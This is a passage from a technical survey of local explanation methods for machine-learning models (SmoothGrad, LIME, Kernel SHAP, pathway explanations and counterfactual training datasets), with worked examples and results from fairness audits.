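There is little evidence that SmoothGrad gives better explanations rather than just better-looking ones. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to compare with, so they looked at a random sample of 200 images and judged whether the highlighted pixels lay on the object. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels may matter to the network, and averaging would smooth the picture even if they did. *AdaptGrad* (2024) shows that some noisy copies also have pixel values outside the valid range, and that these copies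 add noise to the result. In a credit model, the same problem could produce an applicant with negative debt.

### Fitting a line to the model's answers

SmoothGrad needs gradients, which an outsider may not have and which some models don't usefully provide. A random forest, for example, is a collection of decision trees whose combined output is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is nearly always zero. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method that needs only the model's outputs. They called it LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It works as follows:

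1. Describe the input by a list of parts that a person can understand, such as the words in a document or patches of an image. Each part gets a switch, which is 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is absent.
2. Make many altered copies by switching off random parts. In an image, a patch that is off turns grey.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy *z* a weight that falls with its distance *D* from the original *x*: $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. The number σ is the *kernel width*.
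5. Choose the *K* most useful parts with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Then fit an ordinary weighted regression on those parts alone.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where *z*′ is the list of switches for the copy *z*, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty that rules out any model with more than *K* coefficients. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees took less than three seconds on a laptop in 2016.

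The best example in the LIME paper is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94% of the test data, which would satisfy most people. LIME's coefficients for one post showed that the prediction depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset and would probably fail elsewhere. A gradient might have revealed the same quirk, but LIME showed it using a handful of words and without access to the model's internals.

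Ribeiro and colleagues also described two cases where the method fails. If a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. And if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will fit it well there. In that case, LIME can report how badly its linear model fits the altered copies of the input.

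### When the two methods agree

LIME seems to have little in common with SmoothGrad, since one fits a line to outputs and the other averages slopes. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that a variant of LIME gives the same answer as SmoothGrad on average. The variant, C-LIME, adds Gaussian noise to continuous features instead of switching parts off, and fits an ordinary regression to the results. If *a* is a random input from a Gaussian distribution centred on *x* with covariance matrix Σ, then both methods converge to

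$$\Sigma^{-1}\,\text{cov}(a, f(a))$$

When the noise is independent and equally large for every feature, each feature's coefficient is the covariance between that feature and the output, divided by the variance of the noise, which is the textbook formula for a regression slope. The coefficient also equals the average gradient with respect to that feature, which follows from Stein's lemma, a property of Gaussian distributions.

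Suppose we explain max(0, *x*) at *x* = 0.1 using the random inputs −0.9, −0.4, 0.1, 0.6 and 1.1. The outputs are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 1.1, and the regression line through them has a slope of 0.56. Three of the five inputs are above zero, so SmoothGrad gives 0.6. With enough random inputs from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the slope and the SmoothGrad value would both settle at 0.54. The regression line would then pass through about 0.45 at *x* = 0.1, where the function is only 0.1, so a line that describes the neighbourhood well can be quite wrong at the input it is meant to explain.

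The theorem requires all features to be continuous, both methods to use the same Gaussian noise, and C-LIME to drop both LIME's distance weights and its limit on the number of coefficients. The standard LIME software meets none of these conditions by default, partly because it splits continuous features into ranges before fitting. A feature such as sex, coded as 0 or 1, is not continuous, but some fairness auditors apply SmoothGrad to protected attributes anyway.

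Where the conditions hold, an outside auditor can use C-LIME to estimate SmoothGrad's output from numerical scores alone, though this takes more queries than SmoothGrad does. In Agarwal and colleagues' guarantees, the number of samples required grows with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, and slightly faster than the number of features for C-LIME. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than the guarantees require, and SmoothGrad still needed fewer than C-LIME.

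They also proved that the explanation cannot change abruptly. If the model's gradient is never longer than *G*, moving the input by a distance *r* changes either explanation by at most *Gr*/2σ. For the single ReLU with σ = 1, a move of 0.1 can change the coefficient by at most 0.05, whereas the raw slope jumps from 1 to 0 as *x* crosses zero. Neighbourhood methods therefore have a consistency at borders that exact formulas lack. But the guarantee improves as σ grows even if a wide neighbourhood is irrelevant to the applicant's question, so it gives little reason to prefer one width to another.

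### Kernel SHAP

Nothing in LIME dictates how fast the weights should fall with distance. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed to derive the weights from three requirements. The contributions must add up to the prediction, absent features must get nothing, and a feature's contribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination. They showed that only one set of contributions meets all three, the *Shapley values* from the theory of cooperative games:

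$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *M* is the number of features, and *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when we know only the features in the subset *S*. The formula averages what feature *j* adds to the output over every subset of the other features.

With 20 features there are more than a million subsets. Kernel SHAP avoids the long sum by turning it into a regression like LIME's. It draws subsets of features, keeps the person's values for those features, fills in the rest from reference data, and runs the model. It then fits a linear model in which a subset of size |*S*| has the weight

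$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

The empty and full subsets have infinite weight. This forces the linear model to agree exactly with the real one when all features are missing and when all are present, so it must match the person's own prediction, which the line in the ReLU example did not. In practice, software such as *shapr* (2025) can replace infinity with a large number like a million, and it samples subsets when there are too many to use them all.

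For example, the two-unit network from the previous section outputs 0 at (2, 1) and 1 at the baseline (0, 0). With only $x_1$ present, the input is (2, 0) and the output is 5. With only $x_2$ present, the input is (0, 1) and the output is 1. So $x_1$ adds 4 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second, an average of 1.5. $x_2$ adds 0 when it comes first and −5 when it comes second, an average of −2.5. The two contributions add up to −1, which is the prediction minus the baseline output. The regression gives the same two values.

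Kernel SHAP's weights do not consistently fall with distance from the input, although people usually call it a local method. With four features, an artificial applicant who keeps one of the real applicant's features has the same weight as one who keeps three, and twice the weight of one who keeps two. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that LIME's weights and the Shapley weights divide nonlinear effects between features quite differently.

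The explanation also depends on the values chosen for the missing features. Kernel SHAP usually fills them in as if features were independent, which can combine a high income with the postcode and job title of someone poor. The alternative is to draw values consistent with the known features. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two approaches give the same Shapley values only when the features are independent.

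### One framework for eight methods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that all these methods solve the same kind of problem, which they call *local function approximation*. The user chooses a class *G* of simple models, a distribution 𝒵 of random changes ξ, and a loss ℓ that measures disagreement between the real model *f* and a simple model *g*. The explanation is the simple model with the lowest expected loss:

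$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

For all eight methods in their paper, *G* is the set of linear models. The methods differ only in the other two choices:

| Method | How it changes the input $x_0$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Adds Gaussian noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | Adds Gaussian noise | Gradient matching |
| Gradient | Adds Gaussian noise that shrinks towards zero | Gradient matching |
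| Integrated gradients | Multiplies the whole input by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the whole input by a random number just below 1 | Gradient matching |
| LIME | Sets random features to zero, with weights that fall with distance | Squared error |
| Kernel SHAP | Sets random features to zero, with Shapley weights | Squared error |
| Occlusion | Sets one feature at a time to zero | Squared error |

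Gradient matching penalises the squared distance between the gradient of *f* and the gradient of *g*. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, and the value that minimises the average squared distance to a set of values is their mean. The best linear model under this loss therefore has the average gradient as its coefficients, and this average is SmoothGrad.

The table also includes the plain gradient, which is the limit as the neighbourhood shrinks. So the coefficients of a ReLU network's exact local formula are one case of the neighbourhood view, and the disagreement with the previous section is about how large the neighbourhood should be. Some methods do not fit the framework, including the full-gradient method, which scores biases as well as features.

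Han and colleagues then prove that no explanation is best on every neighbourhood. Let *d*(*f*, *G*) be the worst-case loss of the simple model that comes closest to *f* over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its maximum loss on some other neighbourhood is at least *d*(*f*, *G*). In the proof, this second neighbourhood is the set of points on the straight line from $x_0$ to the input where the explanation's loss is largest.

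The straight line with the smallest maximum error for max(0, *x*) between −1 and 1 is 0.25 + 0.5*x*, which is off by 0.25 at −1, 0 and 1. The line *y* = *x* matches the function exactly near 0.1 but is off by 1 at −1.

The "no free lunch" theorem is weaker than its name might suggest. The second neighbourhood can extend to an input that nobody cares about, and the result doesn't show that two sensible neighbourhoods ever conflict. In practice, it means that asking for the best explanation makes no sense until one has said which changes to the input the explanation should cover.

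They judge each method by whether its explanation recovers the real model when that model is itself linear. With continuous data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass this test, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. With yes-or-no data, adding small amounts of noise makes no sense, so they recommend LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion. For features with several separate values, such as the number of children, they think none of the eight methods is suitable. Among the methods that pass, the user should choose one whose neighbourhood fits the purpose.

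This rule is too strict for someone who wants to know where a score came from rather than how it would change, since in a linear model a feature's weight multiplied by its value gives the feature's contribution to the score. Han and colleagues also show that a small change to the loss would make integrated gradients and gradient × input satisfy the rule. But setting features to zero has a deeper problem with continuous data, because it tests only two values of each feature. If the output follows a wave that is zero at both values, the method will show no effect.

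They tested the theory on life expectancy data from different countries and on FICO's home equity data, using 100 test cases from each. In one experiment they changed the features each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction moved. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP and the other methods that multiply by the input did best. When they added small amounts of noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A benchmark that uses only one kind of change will therefore favour the methods built on that kind of change, which can affect a paper's claim that its method is the most faithful.

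### The kernel width

LIME's users set the size of the neighbourhood with one number, σ, and the coefficients can depend heavily on it. Take the two-unit network at (2, 1) again, switch features off by setting them to zero, use all four combinations, and add 1 to the squared distance for each feature that is off. Without a limit on the number of coefficients, LIME gives:

| Kernel width σ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
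|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.91 | −4.91 |
| 0.85 | 0.00 | −4.00 |
| 1.06 | 0.46 | −3.54 |
| 100 | 1.50 | −2.50 |

The third row uses LIME's default kernel width, which *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives as three quarters of the square root of the number of features. At a slightly narrower width of 0.85, the coefficient of $x_1$ would have been zero, and an even narrower kernel would have reversed its sign. LIME's defenders can reply that each row is a correct average. Removing $x_1$ raises the output by 1 if $x_2$ is present and lowers it by 4 if $x_2$ is absent, and the kernel width determines how much weight each case gets.

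In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) found a case where that reply does not work, using the version of LIME for numerical tables. Their model was 10$x_1$ − 10$x_2$, and it ignored eight other features. The model is linear, so its slopes are the same in every neighbourhood. With a width of 1, LIME gave $x_1$ a coefficient of about 11.4 and $x_2$ one of about −4.1, although both features matter equally. With a width of 0.53, only the coefficient on $x_2$ vanished.

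This version of LIME divides each feature's range into four intervals, and its regression uses only whether a random sample falls in the same interval as the person. The coefficient then compares the model's average output inside the interval with the average outside. If the interval is in the middle of the range, the samples outside it include both higher and lower values. At one particular neighbourhood width, the weighted averages inside and outside are equal, so the feature appears to have no effect. An auditor could therefore miss a real dependence on age, and a company could try to hide one by searching for that width.

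Garreau and von Luxburg also found that, for linear models, each coefficient is proportional to the true slope, though the multiplier differs between features, and features the model ignores get coefficients close to zero. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) later confirmed the second result. Garreau and von Luxburg described how to choose the width in a principled way as an open question.

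Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, showed that very narrow kernels fail for another reason. LIME draws its samples without regard to the kernel width and applies the weights afterwards, so with a narrow kernel almost all the weight falls on the original input, and one point cannot determine a line. In their test on a random forest trained on wine data, a width of 0.1 gave every feature a coefficient of zero, and increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. For text, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) similarly finds that widening an already wide kernel has little effect, while narrow kernels cause problems.

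s-LIME addresses the problem by drawing the samples at about the right distance to begin with and weighting them equally. Where the model has a gradient, the coefficients then approach it as the neighbourhood shrinks, instead of falling to zero. In a test on the COMPAS data about reoffending, using a logistic regression whose important features were known, ordinary LIME found on average 52% of those features and s-LIME found all of them. For a small neural network on the same data, s-LIME raised R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the linear model accounts for, from 0.31 to 0.79. The method doesn't work for text, which cannot change continuously, and is of little use for decision trees, because their gradient is zero almost everywhere.

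Gaudel and colleagues also recommend choosing the width that gives the highest R². In their tests, those widths were also the best for identifying the important features. For one deep network, the best width was 200 times larger for one input than for another, so a single default could not have suited both.

A linear model fits a ReLU network perfectly inside any one of the network's linear regions, so choosing the neighbourhood with the highest R² always means choosing one small enough to lie within a single region. For max(0, *x*) at *x* = 0.1, that limits the changes to less than 0.1 and gives a slope of 1, the same result as the exact local formula. A good fit shows that the line describes its neighbourhood accurately, but the user still has to decide whether that neighbourhood contains the changes they want to know about.

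### Where practice stands

People still mostly set the width by hand. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) ran LIME with a width of 0.1 and only 200 samples per prediction. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) still lists instability and the choice of width among LIME's main difficulties. Much recent work changes other parts of the method. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* replaces the linear model and reports errors that are lower and vary less than LIME's, though a more flexible model can be expected to fit better. Readers may also lose the single weight per feature that made LIME attractive. *ABLE* (2025) builds the neighbourhood from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the prediction.

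Researchers now often measure whether an explanation stays the same when they run the method again. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) repeated each LIME explanation ten times with new random samples. The coefficients were very consistent for detecting faults in energy systems, but varied more when a neural network predicted energy use for buildings near the boundary between two building types. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) tests whether the scores of different features are far enough apart for their order to be reliable. The result depends noticeably on the threshold the user sets for this distance.

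These checks detect sampling noise but not a poorly chosen neighbourhood. In Garreau and von Luxburg's example, the coefficient on $x_2$ stayed close to zero across repeated runs, so it would have passed any test of repeatability. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, concluded that relying on LIME, SmoothGrad and SHAP may be worse than not using them, partly because people tend to trust explanations even when they are wrong or random. This warning is fair, but it also applies to exact formulas. Sarpong and Commey propose a more modest step, a ten-item checklist intended to ensure that anyone who publishes an attribution also states the assumptions behind it.

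Another line of work asks how many local explanations a model really needs. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, who also prove that LIME and Shapley values can credit features that are irrelevant to a prediction, group people for whom the same features matter and give everyone in a group the same explanation. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, start from a large set of local linear models, typically 500, made with LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad or a similar method. They test every local model on every person in the data and keep the few that work best together. One measure of success is *coverage*, the share of people for whom at least one model in the chosen set *S* is accurate to within a tolerance ε:

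$$C(S, \varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\Big\{\, j : \min_{i \in S}\, \ell\big(g_i(x_j), \hat{y}_j\big) \leq \varepsilon \Big\}\Big|$$

Finding the best set of a given size is too slow, so a greedy algorithm adds one model at a time, always choosing the one that improves coverage most. Its coverage is guaranteed to be at least 63% of the best possible, and in practice it came close to the best. A second version minimises the average error, and a third balances coverage and error.

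They tried the method on twelve datasets, with models that included neural networks and random forests. On many of them, five linear models approximated the original model about as well as all 500 did, and sometimes better. In simulated data from particle collisions, four models were enough, and their coefficients agreed with what physicists expect of jets produced by quarks and gluons. The description of the mortgage network in the previous section shrank similarly, from 62 exact formulas to three approximate ones. This is probably the most practical form of the neighbourhood view, because an auditor can read five sets of coefficients.

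The method's way of assigning people to models is less convincing. It gives each person in the data the model whose output is closest to the prediction for that person, but a linear model can match one prediction by chance even if its slopes are quite wrong. Seppäläinen and colleagues partly guard against this by also testing each model on the person's five nearest neighbours. A new person gets the model of the most similar person in the data. People who share a model may not resemble one another, so it may be hard to describe the group to which a given set of coefficients applies.

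On the Adult census data, a standard dataset in fairness research, a single linear model for everyone matched the neural network better on new people than the full sets of local models did, though it came within the tolerance for only about 60% of people. The local models matched the network more closely on the people they were fitted to, but much of that advantage disappeared when the method had to choose which local model to use for a new person.

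## The case for explaining by activation pattern

An exact local formula and a line fitted over a neighbourhood both give one coefficient per feature. In a ReLU network, that coefficient sums the feature's effects through many hidden units, and effects with opposite signs can cancel. Some researchers therefore look at the individual units in the activation pattern.

Lim, Jo and colleagues give a small example of cancellation in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*. Their network has two units in the first hidden layer and one in the second:

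$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 4)$$

$$h_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 - h_2 + 2), \qquad \text{output} = h_3 - 1$$

At the input (1, 4) all three units are on, the output is 3, and the local formula is 5 − 2$x_1$. The coefficient on $x_2$ is zero because raising $x_2$ by 1 adds 1 to the output through $h_1$ and subtracts 1 through $h_2$. But $h_2$ switches off once $x_2$ falls to 3, and any further fall lowers the output, which is 2 at (1, 2). If $x_2$ were age, an auditor with only the formula might wrongly conclude that age has no effect on the output.

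### Critical pathways

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, look for the units that contribute most to a prediction. They use the term *pathway* for a subnetwork that connects the input to the output. Earlier researchers had searched for pathways by pruning, or removing as many units as possible without changing the output. Pruning could remove about 87% of the units in VGG-16, an image classifier.

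Khakzar and colleagues object that removing an active unit changes the inputs to later units and can switch on units that were off for that image. To show this, they wrote a pruning algorithm that looks for such units. When it kept 10% of VGG-16's units, about 69% of those had been off in the original network. The earlier pruning method did much better with its usual starting values, but about 8% of the units it kept had been off. So a pruned network can give the right output using units that did not contribute to the original prediction.

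Their alternative is to score each unit by its contribution. If $a_k$ is the unit's output, the quick version of the score is

$$c_k = \left|\, a_k \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{output}}{\partial a_k} \right|$$

which estimates how much the network's output would change if the unit gave zero. A slower version applies integrated gradients to the units instead of the input features. Both versions give zero to a unit that is off, so such a unit can't enter the pathway.

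They then freeze every unit outside the pathway at the value it had for this input. The output stays the same, and only the pathway units still respond when the input changes. All of these are on, so each receives a sum $z_k$ above zero, and the frozen network is exactly linear within a ball of radius

$$r = \min_k \frac{|z_k|}{\lVert \nabla z_k \rVert}$$

around the input. This is the same kind of safety margin that Barua and colleagues compute, but only for the units in the pathway. The coefficients inside the ball are the *pathway gradient*.

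This theorem is weaker than it seems because it shows only that *r* is above zero, and an ordinary ReLU network is also linear in some ball around almost every input. Freezing units removes their borders, but it can also make the remaining units respond more steeply, so the ball may even shrink.

The pathway gradient also differs from the gradient of the full network. The network used earlier to illustrate exact formulas has output 2$h_1$ − 3$h_2$ + 1, where $h_1$ = max(0, $x_1$ − $x_2$) and $h_2$ = max(0, $x_1$ + $x_2$ − 2). At (2, 1) both units give 1, so their scores are 2 and 3. If we keep only $h_2$ and freeze $h_1$, the coefficients are (−3, −3), while those of the full network are (−1, −5). Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 lowers the full network's output by 0.1 and the frozen network's output by 0.3. The pathway gradient correctly describes the effect through the most influential unit, but an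 applicant who used it to plan a change would miscalculate the effect on the output.

The evidence for the method comes from tests on photographs. In one test, Khakzar and colleagues removed the pixels that each method ranked highest, trained a new network on the altered images and measured its accuracy, which should fall if the removed pixels mattered. The table shows the area under the curve of accuracy against pixels removed, so lower is better. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and Birdsnap contains photographs of birds.

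| Method | CIFAR-10 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| GradCAM | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Pathway gradient | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| Pathway gradient, smoothed | 0.524 | 0.090 |

The pathway gradients here use units chosen by integrated gradients, so the second and fourth rows apply integrated gradients to pixels and to units, respectively. Working with units is clearly better. GradCAM also works with units, since it combines the outputs of the last convolutional layer, and it does about as well as the unsmoothed pathway gradient.

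The result was similar in a test that removed the least important pixels first. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the pathway gradient scored 0.010 and integrated gradients on pixels scored 0.041, where lower is again better. The maps also changed when random numbers replaced the network's weights, as they should, a check that some popular methods fail.

Khakzar and colleagues suggest that units do better because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. Removing one pixel changes little, whereas a unit responds to a group of pixels. This is plausible, but it makes the results harder to extend to loan applications, whose features are fewer and more distinct. Smoothing also improved the scores, so some of the advantage may come from smoother maps.

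### One route at a time

Lim and colleagues divide the output further, into routes that pass through one unit in each hidden layer. The coefficients of a route are the products of the weights along it, and a route counts only if every unit on it is on. With $W_p$ for the coefficients of route *p* and $b_p$ for its constant, the network's output is

$$f(x) = \sum_{p\ \text{active}} (W_p\, x + b_p) \;+\; \text{terms from the biases of later layers}$$

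A *path* can also include several units per layer. Its coefficients are then the sum over all the routes inside it. The path that includes every active unit has the same coefficients as the exact local formula.

A network with two hidden layers of 32 units has 1,024 routes, and deeper networks have vastly more, so the algorithm has to select among them. It starts at the last hidden layer and works backwards. At each layer, it keeps only units that push the output towards the chosen class by more than a threshold, up to a maximum number set by the user. The user also sets how many layers to go back. Below the earliest layer it reaches, the method uses the ordinary local formula.

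At (1, 4) in Lim and colleagues' example, the route through $h_1$ contributes 3 to the output and the route through $h_2$ contributes −1. The algorithm keeps only the $h_1$ route, so its explanation has the coefficients (−1, 1). They consider this explanation more consistent than the full formula, which mixes a route that supports the prediction with one that opposes it.

The network combines the paths. Near (1, 4), raising $x_2$ slightly has no effect, so an explanation that gives it a coefficient of 1 is wrong about that. Choosing only the units that support the prediction leaves out the evidence against it. Paths are useful to an auditor mainly because they can be listed side by side. The coefficient on $x_2$ is 1 on one path and −1 on the other, which shows a dependence that the total of zero hides.

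The experiments again use photographs. *Insertion* adds pixels to a blank image in order of importance, and a good ranking raises the network's performance quickly, so higher is better. *Deletion* removes pixels from the full image in the same order, and lower is better. Lim and colleagues compared paths with six other methods:

| Network | Insertion, paths | Insertion, best other | Deletion, paths | Deletion, best other |
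|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.936 | 0.928 | 0.179 | 0.168 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.805 | 0.762 | 0.179 | 0.172 |
| Small CIFAR-10 network | 0.833 | 0.790 | 0.239 | 0.142 |

Paths score best on every insertion test but on none of the deletion tests. On CIFAR-10, the best deletion score came from multiplying the exact formula's coefficients by the pixel values, the explanation that paths should improve on. Insertion rewards a method for finding pixels that are enough to produce the prediction, so an algorithm that selects supportive units probably has an advantage on insertion tests.

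The pictures are more persuasive as a tool for finding errors. For a photograph of a fox, one path highlighted the eyes and another the ears. When a network misclassified a photograph of a mantis as a prison, the path for "prison" highlighted a background that looked like bars.

### From shared units to training examples

People who share an activation pattern also share a linear formula. Kim, Mitchell and Wang use this in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* to connect a person's prediction with the training data. They ask whether the prediction would have been different if a few people in the training data had been labelled differently. Labels are the outcomes the network learns to predict, such as "good credit risk", and past prejudice may have affected them.

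A *counterfactual dataset* has the same people and features as the original training data, but up to *m* labels are flipped, and a network retrained on it gives the person a different prediction. Trying every combination is infeasible, since there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 labels out of 10,000. The method therefore ranks the labels in two ways and tries flipping the most promising ones.

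The first ranking estimates each label's influence on training. For a neural network this has no simple formula, so Kim and colleagues use linear regression as a surrogate. If *X* is the table of training features, *y* the list of labels and *x* the person, the regression predicts

$$\hat{y} = x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y = \sum_i z_i\, y_i$$

The prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and $z_i$ is the weight of label *i*. The ranking puts labels with the largest $|z_i|$ first. Because it ignores the sign of $z_i$, flipping some labels near the top can push the prediction the wrong way.

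Suppose three training examples have a single feature, with values 1, 2 and 3, and we want to explain the prediction for a person whose feature is 2. If the model is a line through the origin, the examples' weights in the prediction are 1/7, 2/7 and 3/7. The example at 3 has the most influence, although the one at 2 has the same feature value as the person.

The other ranking uses *activation similarity*. Let $b_k(x)$ be 1 if hidden unit *k* is on for the input *x* and 0 if it is off. With *d* hidden units, the similarity between the person and a training example *x*′ is one minus the share of units that differ:

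$$\text{Sim}(x, x') = 1 - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \mathbf{1}\{b_k(x) \neq b_k(x')\}$$

In practice, units in the last hidden layer have a weight of 1, and the weight halves with each earlier layer. For example, if a network has two hidden layers of four units each, and two inputs differ in one unit of the last layer and two units of the first, their unweighted similarity is 5/8 and their weighted similarity is 4/6, or 2/3.

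The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Train the network and record the person's prediction.
2. Rescale the two scores for each training example and average them.
3. Discard examples that a filter excludes. The filter can, for instance, keep only people in the same protected group with the same outcome.
4. Flip the top label, retrain and check the prediction. If it hasn't changed, flip the top two, and so on up to *m*.

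Another filter selects the people to test, such as those whose prediction stays the same when their protected attribute changes. A direct test of the attribute would detect no problem for these people.

Kim and colleagues tried this on seven datasets common in fairness research, using networks with two hidden layers of 4 to 32 units. They allowed flips of about 0.1% of the labels, or one label on the three smallest datasets and 4 to 28 on the others. On the small datasets, they could also count all the cases that exist by trying every eligible label. One baseline flipped labels at random, and the other flipped the labels of the people with the most similar features.

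| Dataset | People tested | Existing cases | Found by the method | Found at random | Found by feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Student | 121 | 24 | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| German credit | 182 | 38 | 38 | 17 | 15 |
| COMPAS | 200 | unknown | 27 | 10 | 5 |
| Default | 200 | unknown | 18 | 5 | 8 |
| Bank | 200 | unknown | 24 | 9 | 11 |
| Adult | 200 | unknown | 44 | 15 | 15 |

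On the four larger datasets, the method changed the prediction for 9–22% of the people tested, compared with 2.5–7.5% for the baselines. On the small datasets, each search could use only about a tenth of the eligible labels, so finding all 38 cases on German credit is a good result.

### How much the activation pattern adds

The regression weights depend only on the features, and the surrogate never looks at the network. An ablation, in which Kim and colleagues ran each ranking alone, therefore shows how much of the success comes from the activation pattern:

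| Dataset | Both rankings | Surrogate only | Activation similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 20 | 18 | 15 |
| German credit | 38 | 38 | 34 |

Activation similarity adds two cases on Student and none on the other datasets, but it speeds up the search. On German credit, the combined ranking had found 32 cases after two attempts, compared with 27 for the surrogate alone.

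A stronger argument for activation patterns is that, on the two datasets with enough cases to compare, the similarity of two people's activation patterns is a better guide to which labels matter than the similarity of their features. Activation similarity alone found 34 cases on German credit and 15 on Student, while feature distance found 15 and 10. On the tiny Salary dataset, feature distance found 3 cases and activation similarity found 1.

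The usual tool for this is the *influence function*, which estimates, without retraining, how a small change in the weight of one training example would change a prediction. Kim and colleagues found influence functions too slow to include in the comparison. On the Student dataset, four versions of the influence function took between just under 1 hour and 70 hours per person, while Kim and colleagues' method took about 4 seconds, including all retraining.

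These times probably reflect the software more than influence functions themselves. The Student network has only about 2,300 weights and biases. The part of the calculation that takes the most computation is a table of second derivatives, with one row and one column for each weight or bias. A modern computer can invert a table of that size in seconds, and the same table can be used for every person tested.

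For logistic regression, the calculation is already fast. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, studied almost the same question three years earlier, and their algorithm took 19 to 300 milliseconds per prediction. On loan data, it proposed labels to flip for 61% of the predictions, and retraining confirmed the change for 49%. Influence functions for deep networks have also improved. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, predicted the effect of removing random training images from CIFAR-10 with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods they tested.

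### Does a changed prediction mean the labels were biased?

A counterfactual dataset directly shows that a prediction is sensitive to a few labels. Kim and colleagues describe it as evidence of a potentially unfair prediction, but those labels may be correct.

Suppose a network predicts a low income for one woman, and the prediction changes when we relabel a similar woman in the training data from low income to high. If the second woman really had a low income, the original label was right and relabeling her introduced an error. The search would find this case just as easily as one in which the original label was wrong, because it never checks labels against outside evidence. The filter favors labels that somebody might suspect, but it doesn't establish whether they are wrong.

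Even an accurate label can reflect discrimination. For example, a woman's recorded income may be low because her employer underpaid her. That is a concern about using such labels, but it applies whether or not flipping one changes anyone's prediction.

A search limited to flipping 0.1% of the labels can also miss widespread bias. If past decision-makers rejected thousands of qualified applicants from one group, flipping 28 labels may not change any prediction. The search is best at finding predictions that depend on a handful of examples, and widespread bias may not produce many of these.

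The results are more useful as a shortlist of training labels to check. Yang and colleagues suggest that a person could use this list to contest a decision. If the few labels that matter turn out to be wrong, the decision is worth reviewing. In one of their examples, a classifier flagged a harmless post as hate speech, and correcting one mislabelled training post would have fixed the error.

Yang and colleagues tested whether such a method finds biased labels by planting some in a loan dataset. They gave each person an arbitrary tag, X or Y, and relabelled 90% of the qualified people with tag X as defaulters. They then looked at people the model had misclassified. For those with tag X, on average 60% of the labels their method picked were planted, compared with 23% for those with tag Y. The method clearly detects the bias, but about 40% of the labels it picked for people with tag X were not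 planted.

*AIM* (2024) describes a method for finding biased examples. In one test on synthetic data, the researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the people in a target group. Across tests with different kinds of bias, the method's detection accuracy was 97.0–99.8%. If that figure counts every example, a detector that flagged nobody would score at least 90% on the flipped-label test, so the result is good but less impressive than it looks. Removing the flagged examples also made predictions fairer on several measures, while removing random examples did not.

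*On the Cause of Unfairness* (2023) estimates how a fairness measure for the whole model would change if training examples had different properties, such as membership of another demographic group. This is closer to what most auditors want to know, because a change in the gap between groups is at least evidence about whether the model treats a group unfairly, which one changed prediction can't establish.

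### Separating the label from the retraining

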